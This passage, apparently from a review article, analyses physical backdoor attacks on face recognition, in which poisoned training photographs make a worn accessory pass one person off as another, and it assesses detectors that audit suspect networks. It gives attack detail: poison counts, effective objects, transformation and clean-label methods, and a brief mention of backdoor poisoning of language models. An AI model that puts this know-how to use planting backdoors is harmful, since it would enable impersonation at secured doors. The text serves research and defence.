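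Some of the models learned from the poisoned photographs as they were. For the others, Xue and colleagues used a method they call PTB, short for "physical transformations for backdoors". Each time a poisoned photograph comes up in training, there is a 50% chance that software alters it. The software can change its size by up to a fifth, turn it sideways or up and down by as much as 90 degrees, tilt it, change its brightness and add noise. If *T* stands for a random alteration, a poisoned photograph *x′ⱼ* adds on average

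$$\tfrac12\,\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(\theta,T(x'_j),y_t)\big]$$

to the loss. The right-hand term is small only if the network responds to something that survives the alterations. On a head turned by 60 degrees, for example, a square 6 cm wide looks only 3 cm wide, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. A network that has only met the full square may not respond to the narrow one. The imitation is imperfect, since turning a flat photograph narrows the face without bringing the cheek or the arm of the glasses into view.

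The table gives the average attack success rate over the five targets, with the lowest and highest target in brackets for the complex scenes.

| Trigger and position | Simple, not varied | Simple, varied | Complex, not varied | Complex, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% (0–25%) | 78% (65–90%) |
| Triangle, forehead | 96% | 97% | 11% (0–35%) | 82% (60–95%) |
| Glasses, forehead | 96% | 100% | 9% (0–20%) | 79% (70–90%) |
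| Square, chin | 87% | 97% | 10% (0–30%) | 75% (65–85%) |

With 20 photographs per setting, the glasses went from about two successes in the complex scenes to about 16, a difference too large to be luck. Two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1 to 32%, and 16 in 20 with a rate of 56 to 94%. But these margins are too wide to rank the four triggers by figures between 75% and 82%. Using five targets doesn't help much if all five models were tested on the same 20 photographs, as seems likely.

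Xue, He and colleagues report a similar result for a second collection of faces in *PTB*, a longer 2022 version of the study. Varying the photographs raised the success rate in complex scenes from 13% to 85% for the glasses, from 20% to 86% for the triangle and from 21% to 78% for the square.

The forehead and the chin lie between the middle of the face, where triggers worked in the ten-volunteer study, and the ear, where they did badly. Triggers on the chin did slightly worse than those on the forehead in every column but one, though never by more than about one photograph in 20. But a square 6 cm high on the chin probably covers part of the mouth, so this is a weak test of position and poor evidence about small objects near the edge of the face.

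### What else could explain the successes

Xue and colleagues report no photographs of the same wearers without the objects, and the wearers were apparently not among the 100 people the network was trained to recognise. They also don't say how many people posed, or whether the same people appear in both the poisoned and the test photographs. If the same people appear in both, the network could have learned to identify their faces as the target and relied little on the square. Varying the photographs would then have helped it recognise those faces from new angles. This couldn't happen so easily in Wenger and colleagues' study, because every wearer there also had clean photographs under their own name.

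The software altered only the poisoned photographs, so a network could learn to treat odd tilts, noise or darkness as evidence for the target. The clean YouTube frames include turned heads and poor light labelled with the right names, which should limit this effect, but they don't have the same artificial noise or distortion. A few pictures of the wearers in the complex scenes with nothing on their faces would have tested both explanations. The contrast between 9% and 79% shows that varied training images help the attack, but not how much of the 79% depends on the glasses.

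### Who controls the training

Xue and colleagues present their attack as data poisoning, in which the attacker only supplies photographs. But their method alters only the poisoned photographs, and does so anew at each training step, which such an attacker can't do. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, separate attackers who control the training process from those who can only provide data, and consider the latter more realistic. By that division, Xue and colleagues' best results belong with attackers who control the training.

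The network also learned from more pictures than the count of 50 photographs suggests. It trained for 30 passes and, on average, received an altered version of each photograph in half of them, which makes about 750 different altered pictures in addition to the 50 originals.

A company that mirrors, tilts and shifts all its training photographs, as Wenger and colleagues did, also varies any poisoned ones, which may still help the contributor by accident. The poisoned photographs can also vary naturally. Those from 2017 were taken from five camera angles, which may be why that backdoor worked on some pictures taken almost from the side.

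Xue and colleagues compare their method only with training that, as far as they describe it, left the poisoned photographs unvaried, and not with the ordinary practice of varying every photograph. If a contributor's photographs go into an ordinary training run, the success rate in difficult conditions is therefore probably between 9% and 79%. In Wenger and colleagues' video test, the bandana succeeded on 95% of stills taken with a new phone in a new place, which suggests that ordinary variation can be enough for some changes of scene. But that test didn't deliberately combine turned heads, distance and bad light.

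### From 5 to 100 poisoned photographs

Xue and colleagues tested how many poisoned photographs the attack needs by training models with 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 of them, using the square on the forehead and a single target. In simple scenes, success reached 100% with 50 poisoned photographs, and varying them with software made little difference. In complex scenes, with 50 poisoned photographs, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 test photographs (90%) if the software had varied the poisoned ones and on 3 (15%) if it hadn't. Adding more unvaried photographs didn't make the attack effective.

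The number of poisoned photographs and their variety affect the attack differently. Fifty similar photographs were enough to train the network to associate the square with the target, at least when the test photographs looked like the training ones. Adding more similar photographs did little to help it recognize the square from the side. An estimate of how many photographs an attacker needs therefore has to state the conditions in which the attack is supposed to work.

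The figure of 50 comes from one target and one large, high-contrast object. Smaller objects may need more.

### Why published poison rates run from 0.01% to 25%

The poison rate was about 0.01% in 2017 and 25% in the ten-volunteer study, mostly because the two training sets contained different numbers of people. Xue and colleagues' rate of 0.5%, with 100 people, falls in between.

Suppose that a training set has *K* people with *c* clean photographs each, and that an attacker adds *m* poisoned ones under the target's name, for a poison rate of *r*. Then *m* = *rKc*/(1 − *r*), and the target-label share is

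$$\frac{m}{m+c}=\frac{rK}{rK+1-r}$$

At a given poison rate, the share of the target's photographs that are poisoned depends on how many people are in the system, but not on how many photographs each person has. At a rate of 0.5%, poisoned images are 5% of the target's photographs in a system with ten people, 33% in one with 100, and 87% in one with 1,283.

The table applies this to the experiments, assuming the target has an average number of clean photographs. The row for 2017 uses the edited images, not the test with real glasses.

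| Experiment | People | Clean photographs of the target | Poisoned images | Poison rate | Target-label share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, edited glasses | 1,283 | About 470 | 57 | 0.01% | 11% | About 90% |
| Xue and colleagues, square, simple scenes | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.5% | 33% | 100% |
| Ten volunteers, 2020 version | 10 | 32 | 36 | 10% | 53% | Above 95% for six objects |
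| Wenger and colleagues, VGG16 | 10 | 43 | 143 | 25% | 77% | 98–100% for six objects |

The successful attacks in these experiments used between 36 and 143 poisoned images, a roughly fourfold range. The poison rate varied far more, from 0.01% of the training set to a quarter of it. A person could collect even 143 photographs in an afternoon, whatever share of the training set they make up.

The 11% for 2017 is the roughest figure in the table because the number of images per person varies so much in the YouTube collection. According to *Neural Class-Specific Regression for face verification* (2017), 340 of its 1,595 people have at least 500 images each and account for 370,319 of the 621,126 images. Those 340 people average nearly 1,100 images each, which leaves about 240 each for the other 943 people in Chen and colleagues' version. With 57 poisoned images, the target-label share would be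 about 5% for a typical member of the large group and 19% for one of the rest. Chen and colleagues chose their target at random, so the target was more likely one of the 943, and 19% may be a better guess than 11%. The share would be higher still after subtracting the images they set aside for testing and for making poison.

Poison rates also have different denominators in different papers. *Wicked Oddities* gives its rates as shares of the target's images, so the 5, 10 and 20% in its tests on a standard ten-class dataset are 0.5, 1 and 2% of all the training data. Its 10% and Wenger and colleagues' 10% are therefore different quantities.

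### Whether the count is what matters

In Wenger and colleagues' test with 65 added public figures, the attacker probably still supplied about 143 poisoned photographs, though these made up a smaller share of the whole collection. Sunglasses worked as well as before, which gives some support to the idea that an attacker needs about 50 to 150 photographs whatever the size of the collection. But the same number was no longer enough for dots and tape to work reliably.

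Research on language models suggests the same. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of very different sizes, although the larger ones had trained on far more clean text. But 250 isn't always enough. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a different kind of backdoor and found that none took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

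None of the face experiments varied the numbers of poisoned and clean photographs separately, so the similar counts could partly be a coincidence. One reason to expect that the count isn't all that matters is that Chen and colleagues drew 90 pictures of each person for every training pass. With 57 poisoned images, about 17 of the target's 90 would be poisoned if the target had 240 clean pictures, but only four or five if the target had 1,100. Under that procedure, how often the network is trained on poisoned images depends on their share of the pictures with the target's label, so the same 57 images have more effect when the target has few photographs.

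The clean photographs of other people also matter. Lin and colleagues tested a digital trigger on pictures of handwritten digits, with the most common digit as the target. The attack succeeded more often when they made the class sizes more unequal while keeping the number of poisoned images the same. A similar imbalance could arise in an office where the target has been photographed for years and the wearer only once. With few clean photographs of the wearer, the model has less evidence linking that face to the wearer's own name. The wearers of real objects in 2017 and in Xue and colleagues' study apparently had no clean photographs in the training set. Wenger and colleagues' ten volunteers had about 43 each, so the success of the sunglasses and the bandana in that study is more impressive than its high poison rate suggests.

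Which pictures the attacker poisons can matter as much as how many. In one of *Wicked Oddities*' tests with correctly labelled poison, a small digital patch on a tenth of the target's images succeeded 45% of the time when the researchers picked the images at random, and 92% of the time when they picked those that looked least like the rest of the class. The training method also matters, as the extra images needed for glasses on VGG-Face showed in 2017.

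A poison rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of people, the number of photographs of the target and of the wearers, and how the training used them. An owner could also notice the target-label share by counting the files under each name. Chen and colleagues point out that such a count would have revealed nothing in 2017, because some people already had many times more pictures than others. In Xue and colleagues' set, one person would have 150 photographs while everyone else had 100. Among the ten volunteers, the difference would be obvious, with about 186 photographs for the target and around 43 for each of the others.

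## 2021 to 2025: finding the accessory in a suspect model

Detectors built for digital triggers mostly missed worn objects. Wenger and colleagues ran four of them on their ten-volunteer models, leaving out the earrings. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small change that makes a model give every picture the same name. It flagged 60% of the models with a dot-sticker backdoor, 10% of those with a sunglasses backdoor and none of those with a bandana backdoor. The other three detectors pick out individual photographs. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for poisoned images in the training set. Spectral Signatures found 41% of those with sunglasses and 45% of those with the bandana. Activation Clustering found 47% and 42%, but its false positive rate was 58 to 74%, so it apparently flagged clean photographs more readily than poisoned ones. Both methods assume that a trigger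 activates different neurons from an ordinary face. Wenger and colleagues found that worn objects activate much the same ones, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86, perhaps because the network has already been trained on clean pictures of such objects. STRIP checks new pictures as they arrive, and caught 41% of those with sunglasses and 39% of those with the bandana. It blends each picture with others, and a worn object fades in the blend.

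Raj and colleagues designed a method specifically for faces, which searches for a real accessory that makes the network output one particular identity. Their preprint dates only from June 2025, but they presented the method at an image-processing conference in 2021, so it is about as old as the ten-volunteer study and was not designed to counter later attacks. The auditor needs the network itself and some clean photographs, but no poisoned ones.

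### Computing a rough pattern

Suppose an auditor suspects that some accessory makes the door system in the invented office name Dana. The auditor doesn't know which accessory, so Raj and colleagues start with a pattern that doesn't have to look like anything. They compute a single pattern *v* that makes the network *f* name the suspected target *t* when software adds it to any clean photograph *x*:

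$$\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\mathbf{1}_t,f(x+v))+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_1\Big]$$

The first term, the cross-entropy for the target's name, pushes the network's output towards *t*. Averaging it over many clean photographs forces the pattern to work on different faces. With this term alone, the result could be a faint haze over the whole picture, because many tiny changes add up. The last term, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, penalizes every change, which confines the pattern to the places where it has the most effect.

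The middle term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises edges. If 100 pixels are each brightened by 50, the last term is 5,000 however they are arranged. Total variation is 2,000 if they form a 10 by 10 square, because only the border contributes, but 20,000 if they are scattered singly over the face. The middle term therefore favours compact patches, which look more like objects. The weights *λ₁* and *λ₂* set how much each penalty counts.

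The easiest way to make a backdoored network output the target's name is usually to imitate whatever the poisoned images had in common. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions for backdoor detectors. They call this method of working backwards from a model to its trigger arguably the most successful approach in those competitions.

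### Matching the pattern to a real object

Nobody can wear the rough pattern, so Raj and colleagues collected 50 pictures of sunglasses, hats, fake moustaches, masks and bow ties from the internet. For each accessory, at several sizes, software slides the picture across the pattern and looks for the position where the two differ least:

$$l^*=\arg\min_{l}\sum_{p}\big(\Delta_s(p)-\hat b(l+p)\big)^2$$

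Here *Δₛ* is the accessory at size *s*, *b̂* is the rough pattern, and *p* runs over the accessory's pixels. The software then pastes the accessory onto clean photographs at that position and measures the share of photographs that the network identifies as the target. Raj and colleagues call this share the fooling rate, which is the attack success rate of a guessed object. For each accessory, the software keeps the size with the highest fooling rate, then ranks the accessories by that rate.

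The alternative is a brute-force search that digitally adds accessories to photographs and runs the network on each result. In a hypothetical example, testing 50 accessories at five sizes and 100 positions on 200 photographs would take five million runs. If the pattern supplies the position, the search would take 50,000 runs, plus the work of computing the pattern.

### How often the search found the right accessory

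Raj and colleagues planted 50 backdoors, each with a different accessory, in DeepID networks that recognised the 1,283 people from YouTube. Each backdoor used 500 poisoned images, which made up 0.09% of the training set but about half the images labelled with an average target's name. The attacks succeeded on 99% of images on average, and accuracy on clean images was 98%.

The auditor's collection had accessories similar to the triggers, such as a different model of red sunglasses, but not the triggers themselves. Raj and colleagues counted the search as correct if an accessory of the right kind and colour was among the top five. They also planted ten backdoors that needed two objects at once, such as a red hat and a blue bow tie.

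| Backdoor | Search method | Networks where the accessory found had a fooling rate above 80% | Right kind and colour in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, 50 candidates | Pattern with both penalties | 92% | 74% |
| One object, 50 candidates | Pattern without the edge penalty | 86% | 66% |
| One object, 50 candidates | Brute force | 82% | 56% |
| One object, 151 candidates | Pattern with both penalties | 96% | 68% |
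| One object, 151 candidates | Brute force | 84% | 38% |
| Two objects | Pattern with both penalties | 80% | 20% |
| Two objects | Brute force | 10% | 0% |

The 74% and 56% are 37 and 28 networks out of 50, a gap that could partly be luck. The gap became more convincing when Raj and colleagues added 101 pictures of unrelated objects to the collection, widening it to 34 networks against 19. But a brute-force search that tried every position would by definition find the highest fooling rate. The search used here found lower rates, which suggests that it tried too few positions, so the comparison is mainly about efficiency. The scores may also be inflated, because tied accessories seem to share a rank, so ten accessories that all fool the network every time would all count as first.

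The search often found an accessory that triggered the backdoor but wasn't the one the attacker chose. Such an accessory is nearly as useful as the exact object to an owner checking whether the door is safe, but it could mislead someone trying to work out who planted the backdoor.

The attacker and the auditor used the same five kinds of object. The 101 extra pictures added to the auditor's collection without removing anything, so the results don't show what would happen in the harder case where the attacker's accessory, such as white tape or a bandana, had no counterpart in the collection.

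For the two-object backdoors, each network also trained on photographs showing only one of the objects, labelled with the correct name. A single object then set off the backdoor 1.2% of the time, so trying accessories one by one would almost certainly have missed it. Raj and colleagues split the rough pattern into regions by position and colour. They matched an accessory to one region while keeping the rough pattern elsewhere, then did the same for the next region. This method found a working pair in eight of the ten networks, but the objects were of the right kinds and colours in only two. The auditor also has to decide beforehand how many objects to look for.

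The bow ties are relevant to the earlier question of location. Even the weakest of the 50 single-object backdoors succeeded on 87% of images, and clean accuracy never fell below 96%. If the bow ties were at the neck, the networks learned an off-face trigger without the damage that Wenger and colleagues saw. This may be because Raj and colleagues apparently trained the whole network rather than just its last layers. They also had far more clean photographs.

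### False alarms on clean networks

An auditor who doesn't know the target has to repeat the search for every person the network can recognize. Raj and colleagues flag a network if any accessory has a fooling rate above a threshold for any person. They tested this on ten backdoored and ten clean networks, repeating the experiment ten times. With a threshold of 80%, they caught 94% of the backdoored networks and identified the right target 90% of the time, but they also flagged half of the clean networks. A higher threshold would flag fewer clean networks but miss more backdoored ones. Over all thresholds, the area under the curve was 0.817, which means that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one about 82% of the time.

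A false positive rate of 50% makes the alarm weak evidence of a backdoor. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, an auditor who checks 1,000 models would get about nine correct alarms and 495 false ones.

Raj and colleagues count these alarms as false positives but interpret them as "inadvertent backdoors". This interpretation has some merit, because the alarm only goes off if a picture of an ordinary accessory makes the network give one person's name to more than 80% of the photographs, whether or not anyone intended that behavior. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compares such weaknesses to ordinary software bugs, which also arise without an attacker. Reese and colleagues report that clean models often develop "natural Trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A face recognition network might similarly associate a person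 with a red hat if they wear one in nearly every training photograph.

The number of people on the list also helps to explain the rate. Suppose that, for each person, there is a chance of only 1 in 1,850 that some accessory in the collection makes a clean network name them. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one such person among 1,283 is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1850}\right)^{1283}\approx 50\%$$

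In an office of 20, the same chance per person would produce a false alarm only about 1% of the time. But small training sets also have accidental associations, so the real figure could be much higher.

Nobody has shown that the accessories found on the clean networks would work on a real face. Raj and colleagues pasted every object digitally, in the poisoned images, in the search and in the final measurements. The search can also put an accessory where nobody would wear it, such as a moustache on the forehead, which might fool the network but would be of little use to someone trying to fool it in person. On the backdoored networks, the overlap between the accessory found and the original trigger was about 0.5, meaning they shared half of the total area they covered. Testing whether the flagged accessories work physically would require someone to wear them in front of a camera.

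*EX-RAY* (2021) proposes a way to tell planted triggers from natural ones. It treats a trigger as planted if its features differ from those that normally distinguish the target from the people or things mistaken for it. A red hat that makes the network name Dana is probably a natural trigger if Dana usually wears one, but is more suspicious if none of Dana's genuine photographs shows one. Across thousands of image classifiers, the method removed 78% to 100% of another scanner's false positives, but missed up to 30% more backdoors. Its tests didn't cover real accessories on faces.

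The distinction may not matter much to the owner of a door system, because an accessory that lets strangers in as Dana is a security problem either way. But it matters a great deal when deciding whether to accuse a colleague of tampering.

### Asking vision-language models

Another approach is to inspect the photographs instead of the network. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) show each photograph to five vision-language models, which answer written questions about images: Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1, the last two from OpenAI. The researchers ask each model about anything suspicious, including stickers, unnatural makeup, and hats or glasses that look digitally inserted. They read each answer as "poisoned" or "clean" and use the majority label. They propose running this check on training photographs and again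 at the camera.

The test used 100 images from each of three collections, two of faces and one of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The vote caught all 37 poisoned images, 27 of which were faces. It also flagged five of 90 clean images in the first face collection, one of 83 in the second and two of 90 in the third collection. The advertised accuracy of 100% therefore applies only to the poisoned images. A perfect score on 27 faces is also compatible with a true detection rate of about 90%.

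In all six false alarms on faces, Grok, Gemini and Claude outvoted the two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either face collection, so it was more accurate alone than the five-model vote. Newer models have replaced all five, so each model's error counts are probably out of date.

The poisoned images contained digital makeup or hidden patches, not worn objects. The makeup method comes from *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024), which reported average attack success rates of 96% and 99.8% on two face datasets at a poison rate of 10%. *FIDA* (2026), which uses makeup or eyebrow shape as a trigger, acknowledges that a natural-looking trigger doesn't by itself prove that an attack will work in front of a camera.

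Real sunglasses would be a much harder case for the vision-language models because they don't look digitally inserted. Nothing in a photograph of Marek wearing them is abnormal. The only thing wrong is Dana's name on the label, which the models aren't given. If the models flagged all sunglasses, they would also flag everyone who wears a pair for ordinary reasons.

When the vote flags a picture, Wahida and colleagues try to repair it with computed noise. They repeatedly change the pixels in whichever direction makes a separate classifier *f* more confident of the correct name *y*:

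$$x\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\big[x-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big)\big]$$

Each step changes the pixels by a small amount *α*, and the projection keeps every pixel within *ε* of its original value. After 200 steps, the classifier gave the correct name for every poisoned image. This shows little about removing triggers, because the procedure is given the correct name and changes the image to make the classifier output it. The limit *ε* was also very loose, at 55% of the full brightness range in one face collection and 66% in the other, so the same procedure could probably make the classifier give almost any name.

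The repair needs the person's correct name, which the system doesn't have at a door. In the training folder, a mislabelled poison image of Marek is labelled with the target's name, Dana, so the repair would make him look more like Dana to the classifier. Wahida and colleagues assume the poison is correctly labelled, which provides the right name during training but not at the camera. They also need a classifier trained only on clean images, although they describe a defender who has no verified clean dataset.

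An earlier system from an overlapping team could make its repair without the correct name. In *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise poisoned images and added random noise to the ones it flagged. This reduced attack success to at most 20% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4%. They too tested hidden patches rather than worn objects.

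### Repainting parts of the picture

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need access to the network's inner workings. Software divides each incoming picture into regions. It ignores regions larger than a quarter of the picture, which are probably the main subject or the background, and repaints the others one at a time. If repainting a region changes the classifier's answer, the software treats that region as a possible trigger. It then repaints all the suspicious regions together and classifies the result.

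On a set of ten kinds of everyday object, this cut the success rate of a simulated physical patch from 89% to 5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 80% to 78%. On smaller, blurrier pictures, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 5%, but clean accuracy dropped from 94% to 85%. The patches in these tests measured only three by three pixels, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't test faces or real worn objects. The better of their two repainting methods takes about six seconds per region, which is slow for face recognition at a door.

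The method would be harder to use on faces, because repainting the eyes or mouth can change the network's answer even on a clean photograph. Removing sunglasses might stop the network from identifying Ines as Dana, but the software would have to invent the eyes behind them, and invented eyes wouldn't help the network recognise Ines.

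## 2024 to 2026: a second volunteer study, with one wearer and one target

In most of the attacks so far, anyone who opened Dana's folder would see photos of Marek wearing the trigger. Dao and colleagues, at VinUniversity in Hanoi, tried to plant a backdoor without leaving either another person's face or the object in the folder. They photographed ten new volunteers wearing seven different objects, and found that the same object can work well for one pair of wearer and target and much less well for another.

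The study first appeared in 2024. A revised version, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, came out in March 2026. It added 90 people to the training data and improved the attack methods. The comparison of objects comes from the earlier version.

### The photographs and the poison

The collection has 21,238 photographs. The volunteers wear no trigger in 3,344 of them and one of the seven objects in 9,790: earrings, a fake beard, a headband, a hat, a sticker, sunglasses or a face mask. The other 8,104 are for testing accidental activation. If the trigger photographs were split evenly, there would be about 140 of each volunteer wearing each object, compared with 38 in Wenger and colleagues' study, so a single photograph matters much less. The photographs also vary more in weather, camera angle and distance.

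The group is less varied, with nine men and one woman, all Asian. If the network has more trouble distinguishing their faces than those of a random group, impersonation may be easier among them. Outsiders also can't easily check the results, because the researchers apparently didn't release the face pictures, though they did release their code and the animal pictures from a second experiment.

Unlike mislabelled photographs, the poison has correct labels and doesn't show the object, and the attacker intends the trigger to work for one wearer only. To let Marek pass as Dana, the attacker takes ordinary photographs of Dana, already labelled "Dana", and has software change every pixel slightly, by up to about 3 or 6% of the brightness range in the main tests. The software looks for changes such that training on these pictures shifts the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training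 on photographs of Marek in sunglasses labelled "Dana" would. The attacker therefore needs photographs of Marek in the sunglasses. In the experiments, the attacker also knows the network's design.

The attack success rate here is how often the network identifies this one wearer as the target in photographs with the object. The wearers average more than 300 clean photographs each, and most of these were presumably used to train the network under the wearers' own names. So the object has to make the network misidentify a face it has learned to recognize well, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues tested with real objects. Clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout, unlike in 2021, when earrings made ordinary recognition worse.

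### The same objects on two pairs of people

The table gives the attack success rates for five of the objects, rounded to whole percentages. Each pair is one wearer and one target.

| Object | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Face mask | 94% | 59% |
| Fake beard | 71% | 98% |
| Hat | 63% | 20% |
| Earrings | 11% | 2% |
| Headband | 8% | 0% |

The best object for pair A was the mask, and for pair B the beard. An attacker who had tested only pair A would have chosen the mask and then failed on about four in ten photographs with pair B. The hat's success rate fell by two thirds between the pairs. Earrings and the headband did badly with both pairs, so the choice of object matters a great deal. But among the objects that worked, changing the people made as much difference as changing the object.

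Both the wearer and the target change between the columns, so the table can't show which one accounts for the difference. Testing one wearer with several targets, then one target with several wearers, would help. Ten volunteers make 90 possible wearer-target pairs, so two pairs are a very small sample.

The earrings' failure is also weaker evidence about location than it seems, because the network in this attack never trained on pictures of earrings, only on pictures of the target with changes computed from them. The network may not easily use an object at the ear, which was the explanation in 2021, or the computed changes may not have conveyed such a small object. Training the network on ordinary mislabelled photographs of the same earrings would distinguish between these explanations.

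### Hiding the wearer and resembling the target

Dao and colleagues propose two reasons why an object might work. It can cover the features by which the network knows the wearer, or it can look like something the target wears in ordinary photographs. A simple sum shows how these combine. Let *g* be the lead that the wearer's own name has over the target's when the face is bare. Let *h* be the part of that lead that disappears when the object covers the face, and *e* the evidence for the target that the object adds, whether through poisoning or through a natural resemblance. The network prefers the target's name if

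$$h+e>g$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 8 for both Marek and Ines, and that poisoning makes either sunglasses or earrings add 4 points for Dana. The network recognizes Marek mainly by his eyes, so sunglasses also remove 5 points of his lead. Dana's name then leads by 1 point and, if no other name matters, gets a probability of 73%. Earrings hide nothing, so Marek keeps a lead of 4 points and Dana gets only 2%. The network recognizes Ines mainly by her mouth, so sunglasses remove only 2 points of her lead and Dana gets 12%. But if Dana wears eyeglasses in many training photographs, sunglasses might add 7 points instead of 4, and Dana's name would then lead by 1 point even when Ines wears the sunglasses.

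This would explain why the ranking of objects changes from pair to pair, since *h* depends on the wearer and *e* partly on the target. The activation maps, which differed from volunteer to volunteer, support the claim about hiding. A direct test would be to cover the same area with something the attacker hadn't used as a trigger and measure how far the wearer's own score fell.

Better poison can apparently make up for an object that covers little of the subject, though. In the experiment with animals, a tennis ball beside a cat succeeded on at most 36% of photographs in 2024, and Dao and colleagues suggested that the ball was too minor a feature to outweigh the cat. With the methods of *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* and a different target animal, one attack with a tennis ball succeeded on 75 to 95%.

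### Sunglasses on a target who wears eyeglasses

The clearest evidence about resemblance comes from sunglasses, which Dao and colleagues tested on five wearer-target pairs. For one pair, a network trained without poisoned images identified the wearer in sunglasses as the target 26% of the time. The researchers suspect this happened because the target wears eyeglasses similar in shape and texture to the sunglasses.

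They also ran a simple attack that adds correctly labelled photographs of the target wearing the sunglasses. The table compares it with an attack that uses altered photographs in which the object doesn't appear. In every case, the poison makes up 10% of the target's photographs.

| Pair | Target photographed in the sunglasses | Altered photographs, changes up to 3% | Altered photographs, changes up to 6% |
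|---|---|---|---|
| 1, target has eyeglasses | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| 3 | 0% | 49% | 99% |
| 4 | 0% | 22% | 98% |
| 5 | 0% | 51% | 98% |

Photographs of the target in the sunglasses raised the success rate from 26% to 82% for the pair with the natural resemblance, but had no effect for the other four pairs. That lack of effect fits the general weakness of correctly labelled poison. But if the network already links something like sunglasses to the target, a few more examples can strengthen that association.

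The pairs differ most when the poison is weak. With changes of up to 3%, the success rates run from 0 to 98%, and with changes of up to 6% they all reach at least 98%. An experiment that used only the stronger poison would have found that success hardly depended on who the wearer and target were. The high averages for sunglasses in 2021 may hide the same dependence, because success rates can hardly differ between pairs when the attack succeeds nearly every time.

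To test their explanation, Dao and colleagues removed the training photographs whose features were most like the trigger's and retrained the model. The success rate fell drastically. This is good evidence that those photographs mattered, but they may have shared something besides eyeglasses, such as lighting or camera angle. One pair in five is far too few to show how common such resemblances are.

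Eyeglasses in the clean data had the opposite effect in Wenger and colleagues' study, where they stopped most other sunglasses from setting off the backdoor. Both findings could be explained if a network associates eyeglasses with whoever wears them in training. Sunglasses would then make the network more likely to identify the attacker as the target if the target wore eyeglasses in the training data, and less likely if other people did.

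A baseline averaged over many people would probably miss a pair like this. Suppose a clean network is tested on ten volunteers in sunglasses, mistakes one of them for a particular colleague in the group 26% of the time, and makes no other mistakes. The colleague's share of all answers rises only from 10% to 12.6%, and the average over the ten possible targets stays at 10%. The standard deviation between targets would be about one point, roughly the most that Wenger and colleagues found for their clean models. Their baseline therefore can't rule out that an object made one volunteer look like another.

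Dao and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit such a resemblance by choosing an object that suits the target. Even without tampering, sunglasses that succeed on 26% of photographs might be enough to get through a door that allows repeated attempts.

### Real photographs against edited ones

For the 2026 version, the researchers added 90 public figures to the ten volunteers and tested sunglasses and the fake beard, each on one randomly chosen pair. They used 30 poisoned images for the sunglasses and 26 for the beard, less than 0.3% of the training set. The table compares three kinds of poison, and the last column gives the method that *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* rates best overall.

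| Object | Layers trained | Object pasted on, wrong label | Object really worn, wrong label | Altered photographs of the target, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Last only | 73% | 99% | 95% |
| Sunglasses | All | 17% | 99% or more | 99% |
| Fake beard | Last only | 86% | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| Fake beard | All | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Wenger and colleagues had found that edited photographs of the eventual wearers worked about as well as real ones for planting a backdoor. The weak results for pasted objects in this study qualify that finding. The edited photographs again showed the eventual wearer, with the object correctly placed on the face, but sunglasses succeeded on only 17% of real photographs when the researchers trained the whole network. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* attributes this to the network memorising the pasted picture. Memorising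 is presumably easier when all the layers are trained, which would explain why training only the last layer gave better results.

The studies also differ in the number of edited photographs. Thirty may be too few to make the network generalize beyond the pasted picture, whereas Wenger and colleagues used up to 285, a poison rate of 40%. So edited pictures can replace real ones under some conditions, but an attacker can't rely on them.

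The success rates in the table may be slightly too high, because the researchers used half of the pictures of the wearer with the object to compute the altered photographs, then tested on all the pictures. This makes little difference to the best results. Even if every failure were in the unused half, an overall rate of 95% would mean 90% on that half.

The targets must have been fellow volunteers, because one of the comparison attacks used photographs of the target wearing the object, and only the volunteers had posed for such photographs. So although the study added 90 people, its results don't show whether a volunteer in a fake beard could pass for one of the public figures.

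### A backdoor for one wearer that other people set off

Dao and colleagues limit the backdoor to one wearer so that fewer innocent people will trigger it and report the fault. They argue that the poisoning stays specific to that wearer because the altered photographs carry traces of the wearer's face as well as of the object.

They tested this with one pair. They removed every photograph of the wearer from the training data, put the wearer's name on the altered photographs of the target, and checked whether a newly trained network could recognise the wearer's real face. They conclude that the traces exist. But the pixel changes in this test were twice as large as the largest in the main experiments, so it is weaker evidence of how much of the wearer's face the fainter poison carries.

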